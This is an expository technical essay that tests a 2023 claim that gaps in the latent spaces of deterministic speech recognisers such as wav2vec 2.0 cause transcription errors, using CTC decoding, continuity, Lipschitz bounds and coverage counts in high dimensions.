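# Gaps in the latent space of deterministic sequence models and their errors on unfamiliar inputs

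## How a speech recogniser represents sound, and the claim about empty regions

A sequence model is a neural network that turns one ordered series, such as words or slices of sound, into another, such as letters. Between input and output, the network computes lists of numbers called latent vectors. Each latent vector is a point in the latent space, which is the space of all such lists. A deterministic sequence model computes the same latent vectors every time it receives the same input. Most speech recognisers are deterministic.

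Recognisers make more errors on unfamiliar input, meaning speech from conditions absent from the training data, such as a new accent or a noisy street. One proposed explanation is that the finite set of training examples contributes only isolated points to the latent space, so most of the space may stay empty. If a new recording falls in an empty region, where training did not establish the right label, the recogniser could mislabel it even though it sounds almost the same as a training recording. Each step of this hypothesis could be wrong independently of the others.

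### From sound to letters

A recogniser first cuts the recording into frames, which are short, overlapping slices of sound. The frames are so close together that a spoken letter usually spans several of them.

The encoder, $f$, turns the sequence of frames $X = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$ into a sequence of latent vectors, $Z = f(X) = [z_1, \dots, z_T]$, with one vector for each frame.

The output head, $g$, turns the latent vectors into labels, $y = g(X, Z)$. For each frame it computes a probability for every symbol in the alphabet, and a decoding rule converts those probabilities into text.

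Developers adjust the internal numbers of $f$ and $g$ using training data, which are recordings with correct transcripts. They hold back other recordings, called test data, so that the error rate on them measures performance on new speech.

A deterministic encoder computes one fixed latent vector for each frame of a given recording. A variational encoder computes a probability distribution over latent vectors for each frame, usually a bell-shaped (Gaussian) one defined by its centre and width. During training, the model draws a vector at random from this distribution.

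*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a recogniser from Facebook AI with these parts. Each frame covers 25 milliseconds of audio and a new one starts about every 20 milliseconds, which makes 49 frames a second. A Transformer, a network in which every position can use information from every other, produces a latent vector for each frame, with 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger. The output head is a single linear layer that scores 29 character tokens and a word boundary. The transcribed training set, Librispeech, holds 960 hours of speech, or roughly 170 million frames. The best version reached a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) of 1.8% on the easier Librispeech test set and 3.3% on the harder one.

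Because the Transformer mixes information across the whole recording, the latent vector for one frame depends on all the others. The same "s" sound therefore gets a somewhat different vector in each sentence. Baevski and colleagues use "latent" for the vectors that enter the Transformer, but the vectors that leave it are the ones that matter for wrong labels, because the output head works on those. The model trains on unlabelled audio before it learns from transcripts, up to 53,200 hours in the largest setting, so recordings that nobody transcribed also shape the space. Anyone who measures emptiness has to decide whether to count those recordings as training points.

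Recent systems still use this design. The CTC models in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers more than 1,600 languages, consist of a single linear layer on a wav2vec 2.0 encoder. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) freezes the encoder and trains only the layers on top of it, either two Transformer blocks or a linear layer. Granite Speech, the recogniser used in *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026), passes the output of a frozen CTC-trained encoder to a large language model.

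### Connectionist temporal classification

Forty-nine frames a second is far more than the letters anyone speaks in that time, and a transcript does not mark which frames belong to which letter. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced CTC, a way to train a recogniser without that information. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the ways the letters could line up with the frames.

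CTC adds one symbol to the alphabet, the blank, written here as "–", which stands for no letter. A path assigns one symbol, letter or blank, to every frame. A merging rule, $F$, then turns the path into text by collapsing each run of the same symbol into one and then deleting the blanks. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains that, because of this order, a blank between two identical letters keeps them separate, so a path can produce "hello" instead of "helo". The blank also covers pauses and noise between words, where the network would otherwise have to keep predicting the last letter until the next one began.

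The probability of a transcript $y$ is the sum over all paths that collapse to it:

$$p(y \mid X) = \sum_{A \in F^{-1}(y)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid X)$$

Here $A = [a_1, \dots, a_T]$ is a path, $F^{-1}(y)$ is the set of paths that the merging rule turns into $y$, and $p(a_t \mid X)$ is the probability that the output head gives to symbol $a_t$ at frame $t$. Multiplying these probabilities across frames assumes that the symbols at different frames are independent given the recording. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the sum over paths, across all training examples.

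Take a recording of three frames and an alphabet of "s", "t" and the blank, with these invented probabilities:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Six paths collapse to the transcript "s": sss (probability 0.036), ss– (0.072), –ss (0.072), s–– (0.090), –s– (0.144) and ––s (0.090). The path s–s collapses to "ss" instead. The six probabilities add up to 0.504, compared with 0.109 for the paths that collapse to "t", so "s" is by far the most likely transcript. But the most probable single path is three blanks, at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18, so a recogniser that took the top symbol in each frame would output nothing. Alex Graves describes this weakness in his book *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* and calls the shortcut best path decoding.

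A real recording has too many paths to list. Hannun's formula gives on the order of $10^{40}$ for 100 frames and 50 letters. The computation stays manageable because paths that have produced the same part of the transcript by the same frame can share one running total.

A trained CTC network labels most frames as blank. Its letters appear as brief spikes, as Graves observed, and the probability at each frame is concentrated on very few symbols. *Multilingual TASU* (2026) reports that keeping the ten largest probabilities per frame was enough for a recogniser with 50,002 output classes. This complicates any talk of "the cluster for s", because CTC training doesn't specify which frames are an "s". An "s" sound may last five frames, of which the output head labels one "s" and four blank, and the network learns which frame gets the letter without being told.

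### The claim of 2023

The version of the empty-regions explanation examined here comes from *Variational Connectionist Temporal Classification for Order-Preserving Sequence Modeling* (Nan, Dang and colleagues, September 2023). They claim that the latent space of a deterministic sequence model is "discontinuous and sparse", and that this produces a particular type of error. This is their reason for combining CTC with a variational encoder.

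Their example is a frame of "s" in the word "superseded". During training, the encoder maps this frame to a single point in a cluster with other "s" frames. The clusters are surrounded by "vast unexplored regions in the latent space that lack data coverage". The "s" frame of a similar recording that was not in the training set falls in one of these regions, and the recogniser assigns it to the wrong cluster and transcribes the letter as "t".

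Nan and colleagues credit earlier work on variational models with dealing with discontinuity and sparsity in other fields, and do not present the general idea as new. Their contribution is to apply it to recognisers trained with CTC and offer it as a causal explanation of specific errors. *Variational Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Chao, Chen and Chu, 2020) had already used the name "variational CTC", but for a method meant to fix the spiky outputs described above, which they believe give the network too little practice on the actual letters. Nan and colleagues cite that paper as an example of handwriting recognition, but write on the same page that variational modelling has "not been incorporated with CTC".

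The claim breaks down into five premises:

1. A deterministic encoder turns each input into one point in the latent space.
2. The points from the training data leave large regions of that space uncovered.
3. A near-duplicate, meaning an unseen input that differs only slightly from a training input, can land in an uncovered region.
4. The output in that region can be wrong.
5. An encoder that maps inputs to distributions instead of points would prevent the error.

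Premise 1 is close to a definition, and it holds for a finished recogniser but less well during training. When Baevski and colleagues train wav2vec 2.0 on transcribed speech, they blank out random stretches of ten time steps and random groups of channels, and they skip some Transformer layers at random. The same recording therefore yields different latent vectors on each pass, so even this deterministic model maps a training example to many points. Only measurement can show how far apart those points are, but the contrast between "points" and "distributions" is less sharp than the premise suggests.

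Premises 3 and 4 are only about what *can* happen. They are easy to accept for a space with hundreds of dimensions, but they explain very little. For the claim to explain a recogniser's errors, near-duplicates would have to land in uncovered regions fairly often, and the recogniser would have to get them wrong more often there than elsewhere. Premise 5 predicts a remedy, and it could be false even if the other four are true, because variational training might leave the relevant gaps open. It could also seem true for the wrong reason, since adding random noise in training may improve a recogniser without filling any gap.

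### What the paper offers as support

Nan and colleagues illustrate the claim with a figure in which the clusters for "s" and "t" sit apart, surrounded by a grey uncovered area. The caption describes a speech recognition example based on a deterministic model and cites wav2vec 2.0. Nan and colleagues do not identify the recording, the model version or the training data, and they give no distances between latent vectors.

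The example does not appear to come from the wav2vec 2.0 paper either. Baevski and colleagues print transcriptions of six difficult utterances, and none contains "superseded". They report that with ten minutes of transcribed speech, the model's most common errors are phonetic spellings ("could" becomes "coud"). With all 960 hours, the remaining errors are mostly confused articles, wrongly split words and rare names such as "deucalion". The example could still be a less common error, and Nan and colleagues may have run the model themselves. Even if the model did write a "t" for an "s", the transcript alone would not show where the latent vector was. It could have been in a region full of training points, but on the wrong side of the boundary between "s" and "t".

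The rest of the paper derives two loss functions for training a recogniser with a variational encoder and CTC together. The derivation shows that such training is feasible in theory, but it provides no evidence about whether deterministic recognisers have harmful gaps. The paper reports no experiments, so its conclusion that models trained with the new losses "will achieve continuous and compact latent spaces" and therefore make fewer errors is an untested prediction.

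The closest thing to evidence for the remedy is a remark that variational versions of encoder-decoder models, a rival design without CTC, have outperformed the ordinary versions. The three studies cited there are about generating text, such as summaries. Their better results could have several causes, and they are weak evidence that the remedy would help with an "s" frame in an uncovered region.

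### The two works cited for "discontinuous and sparse"

For the statement that deterministic latent spaces are discontinuous and sparse, Nan and colleagues cite two earlier papers. Neither shows it.

In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, on which most variational encoders are based. They assume that each data point $x$ was generated from a hidden code $z$, and they want to find the likely codes for a given $x$. Computing these exactly is intractable when a neural network connects the two, so they train an encoder to output an approximation, a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They draw codes from it as $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of $x$ and subtracts a penalty, the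 KL term, which grows as the encoder's Gaussian moves away from a fixed reference distribution, the prior.

Kingma and Welling's encoder outputs a distribution because they are solving a problem of probabilistic inference. They do not say they want to fill gaps left by deterministic encoders. Their experiments use images of handwritten digits and faces. They compare their method with two other ways of training probabilistic models, the wake-sleep algorithm and Monte Carlo EM, but not with a deterministic encoder. They do note, citing a review by other researchers, that accurate reconstruction alone is not enough to learn useful representations. This is a criticism of ordinary autoencoders, but it is not about gaps in the latent space. An appendix shows images decoded from a regular grid of points in a two-dimensional latent space. This gives some evidence about coverage, but only for the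 variational model and only in two dimensions.

Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015) come closer in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, because they criticise deterministic sequence models and work with speech. They generate sound with recurrent neural networks, which update a hidden state at each step of a sequence, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. If the update is deterministic, all the variety in the generated speech has to come from the random choice of each output. To turn small differences between those outputs into a different voice or manner of speaking, the network would have to map very small changes in $x_t$ to very large changes in $h_t$. Because developers limit a network's capacity to prevent overfitting, the network has to compromise between a clean signal and enough variety.

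Chung and colleagues argue that a deterministic generator needs to turn small input changes into large internal jumps and has trouble doing so. A hasty reader could take this for a description of a discontinuous latent space, but their argument is nearly the opposite. They do not report that deterministic models suffer from such jumps, and they do not discuss regions without training points.

The experiments by Chung and colleagues also test generation. They compare models by log-likelihood, a measure of how probable held-out data is under a model, where higher is better. On TIMIT, a set of 6,300 English sentences from 630 speakers, the best deterministic network scored 26,643 and a variational one scored at least 28,805. On speech in many accents, the scores were 3,453 and at least 3,952. The gap was much smaller on handwriting, at 1,358 against at least 1,384 for the best variational model.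 None of the experiments involves transcribing speech or comparing a recording with a near-duplicate. The accent data do not test unfamiliar input either, because Chung and colleagues shuffled the half-second clips before splitting them into training and test sets.

Nan and colleagues did look inside a latent space, but it was that of their own variational model. The centre of the latent distribution moved sharply from one time step to the next whenever the waveform changed character, which they present as the model working properly. A sharp move over time within one recording differs from a sharp move between two similar recordings, and "discontinuous" could plausibly describe either. They do not formally define "discontinuous" or "sparse".

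## What it means to call a latent space discontinuous

In mathematics, "discontinuous" describes functions, not spaces. A recogniser contains two functions, the encoder and the output head, and its training data leave a set of points between them. When Nan and colleagues call a latent space discontinuous, they could therefore mean at least four things:

1. Jumps: the encoder sends inputs that are arbitrarily close together to latent vectors that stay far apart.
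2. Steepness: the encoder is continuous, but a small change in the input can cause a much larger change in the latent vector.
3. Separation: the latent vectors of the training examples form separate clusters with nothing between them.
4. Switches: the output changes abruptly along a short path through the latent space.

### Jumps

An encoder $f$ is continuous at an input $x$ if, for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that every input within $\delta$ of $x$ gets a latent vector within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$. It jumps at $x$ if, for some $\varepsilon$, no $\delta$ is small enough. For example, an encoder that outputs 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all other numbers jumps at 0. The inputs −0.001 and 0.001 get latent values that are 1 apart, and so do −0.000001 and 0.000001.

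Ordinary networks cannot make such jumps with real-valued audio. The encoder is a chain of simple operations, such as convolutions, weighted averages and activation functions like ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each operation is continuous, and a chain of continuous functions is continuous. Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2018) write in *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding* that neural networks "can only model continuous functions". A variational encoder computes its centres and widths with the same kind of network, so jumps cannot distinguish deterministic encoders from variational ones.

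There are two exceptions. The first is layer normalisation, a standard part of Transformers, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The formula in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) is undefined when all the entries are equal, and its output jumps there. Leaving aside the learned parameters, it maps (0.001, 0) to (1, −1) but (0, 0.001) to (−1, 1). In practice, software removes the jump by adding a small constant to the variance. With a constant of 0.00001, the two outputs are about (0.16, −0.16) and (−0.16, 0.16), and they get closer together as the inputs do.

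The second exception is a model that rounds its latent vectors. *From Points to Spheres* (Shi, 2025) discusses one such model, the VQ-VAE, which replaces each latent vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. If the list consists of 0 and 1, the nearby values 0.499 and 0.501 become 0 and 1. wav2vec 2.0 also rounds, but only to create targets for its training on unlabelled audio. The vectors that reach its output head are not rounded.

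### Steepness

The stretch factor, or Lipschitz constant, of an encoder is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K \, \|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

The encoder $f(x) = 1000x$ is continuous and has a stretch factor of 1,000. Inputs 0.001 apart get latent values 1 apart, which looks like a jump, but inputs 0.000001 apart get values only 0.001 apart. A continuous function can also have no finite stretch factor. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) gives the example $\sqrt{|x|}$, which stretches distances by a factor of 100 between 0 and 0.0001, and by a factor of 10,000 between 0 and 0.00000001.

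*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) gives stretch factors of 1 for ReLU and 1/2 for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. When one component follows another, the stretch factor of the pair is at most the product of the two. A Transformer layer adds its result $h(x)$ to its input $x$, so its stretch factor is at most 1 plus that of $h$. If $h$ has a stretch factor of 1 in each of twelve layers, the stack can stretch distances by a factor of at most $2^{12} = 4{,}096$.

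That number is only an upper bound, calculated as if every layer stretched most in exactly the direction in which the previous layer did. Castin and colleagues note that such bounds appear to be much larger than the true values. Computing the true value is NP-hard even for simple networks, so nobody can calculate the true steepness of a large recogniser from its weights.

For self-attention, the operation through which a Transformer's positions share information, there is not even a ceiling unless the inputs are bounded. Kim and colleagues prove this for the standard dot-product version. In the simplest case, each position holds one number, and the new value at position $i$ is a weighted average of all the numbers, with weights proportional to $e^{x_i x_j}$. Take three positions holding 0, $R$ and $-R$. At the first position all three weights are 1/3, so the output is 0. If the first number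 rises slightly above 0, the weight shifts from $-R$ towards $R$, and the output rises at the rate

$$\frac{2R^2 + 1}{3}.$$

This is 1 for $R = 1$, 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. The output moves faster as the other two numbers get farther apart, and the rate has no upper bound. Attention is still continuous because the rate is finite for every fixed $R$.

The result matters less for a working Transformer, because layer normalisation keeps the inputs to attention within a fixed radius $R$ that depends only on learned parameters. Castin and colleagues prove that the stretch factor of one attention head on $n$ such inputs is then at most

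$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\| \left( \|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n \right)^{1/2},$$

where $\|V\|$ and $\|A\|$ measure the size of the head's weight matrices. If those sizes and $R$ are all 1, the limit is about 27 for one second of audio at 49 frames a second and about 86 for ten seconds. A longer recording can therefore be more sensitive to small changes, but only in proportion to the square root of its length.

Castin and colleagues also measured the local stretch factor, meaning the steepness around one input, in the language models BERT and GPT-2. On real text of up to 100 tokens, it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so a text ten times as long had a stretch factor about 1.8 times as large. On inputs they built to be difficult, it grew with the square root of the length. In trained GPT-2, however, it could grow faster than the square root, apparently because longer texts also had larger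 vectors. These measurements were of single attention layers on text, so they show that steepness varies from input to input but not how steep a speech encoder is.

### Closeness in text and in sound

Text is made of tokens, which are words or parts of words. One common measure of the distance between two texts is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Different texts are at least one edit apart, so they cannot be arbitrarily close, and an encoder that reads text cannot be discontinuous in the strict sense. A single edit can still change the latent vector a lot, and the encoder's stretch factor is the largest such change per edit.

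That number depends on what counts as an edit. "The drug is unsafe" and "the medicine is safe" are each one word substitution away from "the drug is safe". Counted in letters, "unsafe" is two edits away and "medicine" seven, although "medicine" preserves the meaning and "unsafe" reverses it. An encoder that places "safe" and "unsafe" far apart is steep by letter count, but it is correctly separating opposite meanings.

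Other distances give different answers. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one collection of vectors into another, partly because it can compare sentences of different lengths. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are two word edits apart, but their Wasserstein distance is zero when it is computed on word vectors without position information, because they contain the same words.

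Continuity applies once a text model has replaced each token with a vector, because the rest of the network can process any vector. But a point halfway between the vectors for "safe" and "unsafe" does not correspond to any word, so no user can type it. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) similarly notes that the unlimited steepness of attention is not a significant problem in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded.

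For audio, too, we have to choose how to measure distance. Delaying a pure 1,000 hertz tone by half a millisecond turns its waveform upside down, so the two recordings are far apart sample by sample, yet a listener hears the same tone. Continuity only guarantees something about how close the sample values are, not how similar the recordings sound.

### Separation is a normal result of training

An exact definition of separation requires a hop length $r$. Two training points belong to the same cluster if one can be reached from the other by hopping between training points, with no hop longer than $r$. Suppose the latent values for "s" are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and those for "t" are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. With $r = 1$, there are two clusters with an empty gap 3.8 wide between them. With $r = 0.05$, there are six clusters of one point each. Any finite set of points splits into single-point clusters if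 $r is small enough, so "separate clusters" means little unless $r$ is stated.

Training a classifier well tends to produce this kind of gap. For a choice between two labels, let $m$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one. The model gives the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the training loss is

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

The loss is 0.69 at $m = 0$, where the model is undecided, and falls to 0.13 at $m = 2$ and 0.007 at $m = 5$. It never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing $m$ even for examples the model already labels correctly. With a linear output head, $m$ is proportional to a latent vector's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. One way to increase $m$ is to move the "s" and "t" vectors away from the boundary on opposite sides, which empties the space between them.

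Training can also increase $m$ by enlarging the weights of the output head, without moving the latent vectors. The loss therefore favours a gap but does not guarantee one. It also does not require the single cluster per letter that Nan and colleagues assume, because "s" could occupy several clusters on the correct side of the boundary. CTC constrains the latent vectors even less, because it does not fix which frame carries the letter.

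A continuous encoder can leave gaps in its latent space, so a gap is not evidence that the encoder jumps. If someone gradually morphed an "s" sound into a "t" sound, a continuous encoder would map the sounds to an unbroken path across the gap between the two. The gap exists because the training data contain few of the intermediate sounds. Continuity can even cause a gap. Falorsi and colleagues point out that when data form a closed loop, such as pictures of an object turning full circle, a continuous encoder that gives every picture its own latent vector has to leave a hole in the latent space.

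### Switches are unavoidable when the output is a symbol

A switch occurs where a short path in the latent space leads to a large change in the output. Any model that turns continuous vectors into letters has switches. To find one, we can draw a straight line between a vector that the model labels "s" and another that it labels "t", check the midpoint, keep a half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. After twenty rounds, the ends are about a millionth of the original distance apart and still have different labels. The model could avoid abrupt changes only by giving every vector on the line the same letter.

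The probabilities of the letters can still change smoothly. Suppose a latent value $z$ gives "t" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and "s" the rest. Moving from $z = -0.01$ to $z = 0.01$ raises the probability of "t" from 0.4975 to 0.5025, and the label changes from "s" to "t". A variational recogniser also has to switch labels somewhere, so switches alone are not an argument against deterministic encoders. Their position relative to the inputs the recogniser will receive is what matters.

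A deterministic model that outputs images does not have to choose between symbols, so it can be smooth from input to output. Shi trained a plain autoencoder on 10,000 photographs of faces and decoded ten-step straight lines between pairs of latent vectors. In the printed examples, one face changes gradually into the other. Encoding inputs as points therefore does not by itself make the output change abruptly. These few examples do not rule out bad regions elsewhere, and Shi writes that the latent spaces of such models tend to contain regions without meaningful content.

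### Two measures of holes

Researchers who look for holes in latent spaces mostly use one of two measures, and the measures detect different things. The first compares distances. Falorsi and colleagues take a series of closely spaced inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ along a continuous path and compute, for each step,

$$L_i = \frac{d_{\text{latent}}(f(x_{i+1}), f(x_i))}{d_{\text{input}}(x_{i+1}, x_i)}.$$

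They count a path as discontinuous if its largest ratio is more than ten times the 90th percentile of all the ratios. The final score is the share of 1,000 paths that are discontinuous. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) instead reports the largest ratio divided by a percentile as a graded score, and treats paths that score below 10 as continuous.

Applied to an encoder in this way, the ratio detects jumps and steepness but cannot distinguish them, because it is computed from a finite number of steps. In one experiment on rotations, Falorsi and colleagues used an autoencoder that encoded each rotation as three real numbers. Every path counted as discontinuous, even though the encoder was a three-layer network and therefore continuous. The encoder had to be very steep somewhere, much as the number for a compass bearing drops from 359 to 0 at north.

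The test also misses steepness that is the same everywhere. A path of 100 steps fails if one step has a ratio of 15 and the rest have a ratio of 1, but it passes if every step has a ratio of 15.

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, apply the idea to the decoder. They take closely spaced latent vectors $z_i$, decode each into an output $x'_i$, and compute

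$$\frac{d_{\text{output}}(x'_i, x'_{i+1})}{d_{\text{latent}}(z_i, z_{i+1})}.$$

They credit this formula to Falorsi and colleagues, although the original version measured the encoder. In this form, the ratio of output distance to latent distance detects switches between outputs. If the outputs are single letters, the ratio is zero except at a decision boundary, where it grows without limit as the steps shrink, so every boundary would look like a hole. The ratio is informative only with a finer output distance, such as the Wasserstein distance that Li and colleagues use to search for holes in text models.

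The second measure looks for low density. Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, study variational encoders for text. They combine the Gaussians $q(z \mid x_t)$ of all $M$ training texts $x_t$, called posteriors, into one mixture and compute the negative log-likelihood of a latent vector $z$:

$$-\log \left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{t=1}^{M} q(z \mid x_t) \right).$$

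A high value means that few training examples put any probability near $z$. This measure detects separation, but it does not involve the decoder, so it cannot show whether the output at $z$ is wrong.

Li and colleagues describe the same measure as an average of separate negative log-likelihoods, with the logarithm inside the sum:

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{t=1}^{M} -\log q(z \mid x_t).$$

The two formulas can give opposite answers. Take two training posteriors centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1:

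| Latent value | Mixture of posteriors | Average over posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| 3, at the centre of one posterior | 1.61 | 9.92 |
| 0, halfway between the two | 5.42 | 5.42 |

The mixture formula correctly shows the midpoint as much emptier than the centre of a posterior, but the average makes it look better covered than a training example. When all the posteriors have the same width, the average measures only how far $z$ is from the overall centre of the data.

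Li and colleagues prefer the distance ratio partly because the average can miss a hole lying symmetrically between posteriors, but this objection does not apply to the mixture that Xu and colleagues used. Li and colleagues also offer a proof that the ratio detects every hole the average detects, but it applies the triangle inequality to a squared distance, which does not obey it. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. An empty region where the decoded output changes slowly has low density but an ordinary ratio, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

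A deterministic encoder has no posteriors, so to use the density measure on one, a researcher has to place a distribution around each training point. The width the researcher chooses for these distributions partly determines how empty the space looks.

### The meaning that premise 3 needs

Premise 3 says that a near-duplicate of a training input can land in an uncovered region. Suppose that the near-duplicate differs from the training input by at most $\delta$, and that "uncovered" means having no training vector within a distance $r$. If the encoder stretches distances around that input by at most $K$, the latent vector moves by at most $K\delta$. It can only reach an uncovered region if

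$$K > \frac{r}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $r = 0.5$, the encoder would have to stretch distances more than fiftyfold. Premise 3 therefore holds only if the encoder is steep or has a jump, and ordinary speech encoders have no jumps. Separation creates a gap in the latent space but doesn't move vectors into it, and switches affect only the label a vector receives once it is there.

The encoder must be steep around ordinary training recordings, in the directions in which real recordings differ, such as a slightly different voice or room. A huge stretch factor for the whole encoder isn't enough, because it may come from a strange input that no microphone will ever record, and so can't be used to judge how the encoder treats the "s" in "superseded". The size of $K$ also means nothing on its own. Multiplying every latent vector by 1,000 and dividing the output head's weights by 1,000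 makes the encoder a thousand times steeper without changing any transcript. The distances between training points grow by the same factor, so the test of premise 3 is how far a near-duplicate moves relative to the spacing of the training points around it.

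## What it means to call a latent space sparse, and how much of it training data can cover

Nan and colleagues call a latent space sparse when the training data leave large regions of it without any points. The word usually describes a vector whose entries are mostly zero. Taken literally, their definition fits every latent space, because a finite set of points has zero volume. Whether the data cover a space therefore depends on how large an empty region must be to count as a gap.

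One way to measure coverage is to divide the space into cells of a fixed size and count the cells that contain a training point. Another is to choose a radius $r$ and call a location covered if some training point lies within $r$ of it. In the earlier example, the latent values were 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for "s" and 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for "t". The value 3 is 1.9 away from the nearest training point, so it is uncovered at $r = 1$ and covered at $r = 2$.

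### Counting the cells

At 50 frames a second, the 960 transcribed hours of Librispeech yield about 173 million latent vectors. The coarsest possible grid cuts each of the 768 dimensions of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 in two, which gives

$$2^{768} \approx 10^{231} \text{ cells.}$$

Even if no two frames shared a cell, the training data would occupy only about one cell in $10^{223}$.

In a six-dimensional space, the same cuts give 64 cells, with an average of 2.7 million frames each. The data would be enough for a much finer grid, since ten slices per dimension make a million cells with an average of 173 frames each.

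If each dimension is split in half, every added dimension doubles the number of cells, so 173 million frames can occupy every cell in at most 27 dimensions. Including the 53,200 hours of unlabelled audio raises the limit to 33. Measuring coverage by radius instead doesn't avoid the problem, because halving a ball's radius in 768 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{768}$.

In *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens*, Luo, Gu and Yao (2026) make a similar calculation for a sphere, which suits Transformers because layer normalisation gives all vectors nearly the same length, apart from a learned rescaling. They count the caps needed to cover the sphere, where a cap contains every direction within a given angle of its centre. For an angle of 60 degrees, the minimum is about 5 in 4 dimensions, 86,000 in 64 and $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ in 256.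 Their formula gives about $3 \times 10^{49}$ for 768 dimensions. An angle of 60 degrees is generous, since two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle.

Luo and colleagues also explain why a model needs some of this room. If the space has too few dimensions, it has fewer separate regions than there are distinguishable sounds, so different sounds share a region and the decoder blurs them together. A space can be easy to fill because the encoder has discarded most of the information.

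### Correct transcripts also come from uncovered cells

Premise 2, that the training points leave large regions uncovered, is therefore true, but correctly transcribed speech also falls in uncovered regions. An unseen frame shares a cell with a training frame only if the two fall on the same side of all 768 cuts. Suppose each training frame had a 95% chance of matching the new one on each cut, independently of the other cuts. The chance that any of the 173 million frames matched on all 768 would be less than one in 700 million. Correlated dimensions in a real encoder make matches more likely, but a slightly finer grid would remove those matches.

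Recognisers nevertheless transcribe most unseen speech correctly. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) ran wav2vec 2.0 on 918 clips of 40 speakers from the easier Librispeech test set and measured a word error rate of 4%. If nearly all the frames in those clips fell in uncovered cells, then so did nearly all the frames of the correctly transcribed words, so being in an uncovered cell cannot by itself explain an error.

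The claim could still hold at a larger radius, where training data cover most but not all test frames. Errors would then have to be more common among the uncovered frames. Showing this requires measuring distances for both the frames the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

### Extrapolation is the normal case

Measurements based on a different criterion support the same point. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) ask whether a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between any two locations in it. They call it interpolation when the new point is inside the hull and extrapolation when it is outside.

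They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball. As the number of dimensions $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull if the number of training points $N$ satisfies

$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d},$$

and almost certainly inside if $N$ is larger than that. For 768 dimensions the threshold is about $5 \times 10^{112}$ points. If the formula holds at lower dimensions too, 173 million points would be enough for about 67.

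Balestriero and colleagues then examined the latent space of ResNet18, an image classifier with 512 latent dimensions. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these dimensions at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. A point inside the hull in all 512 dimensions is also inside it in any subset of them, so the share for the full space can't be higher than the share for 30. With 30 dimensions of a random projection of the pixels, 22% were inside, so learning did not bring more test images into the hull.

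Balestriero and colleagues conclude that successful models extrapolate almost all the time, so extrapolation does not indicate poor performance. They infer this from the models' overall performance, without comparing accuracy inside and outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same source, because most of the volume lies near the boundary. In a 768-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 99.96% of the volume.

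The hull is a poor measure of coverage, however. In the example with six latent values, the hull runs from 0.9 to 5.1. The value 3 is inside it but in the middle of the gap, while 5.11 is outside it but only 0.01 from a training point. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images fall outside the hull in image classification, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". The hull test is even less informative where layer normalisation is the last step of the encoder, because the vectors then lie almost exactly on a sphere (or a stretched one, after the learned rescaling), and no point on a sphere is inside the hull of other points on it.

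### The reply that speech occupies a thin surface

One objection to this counting is that speech does not spread through all 768 dimensions. A vocal tract can move in only a limited number of ways, so the encoder may map its sounds to a curved surface of much lower dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface they lie on. For example, a curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 however many dimensions it winds through.

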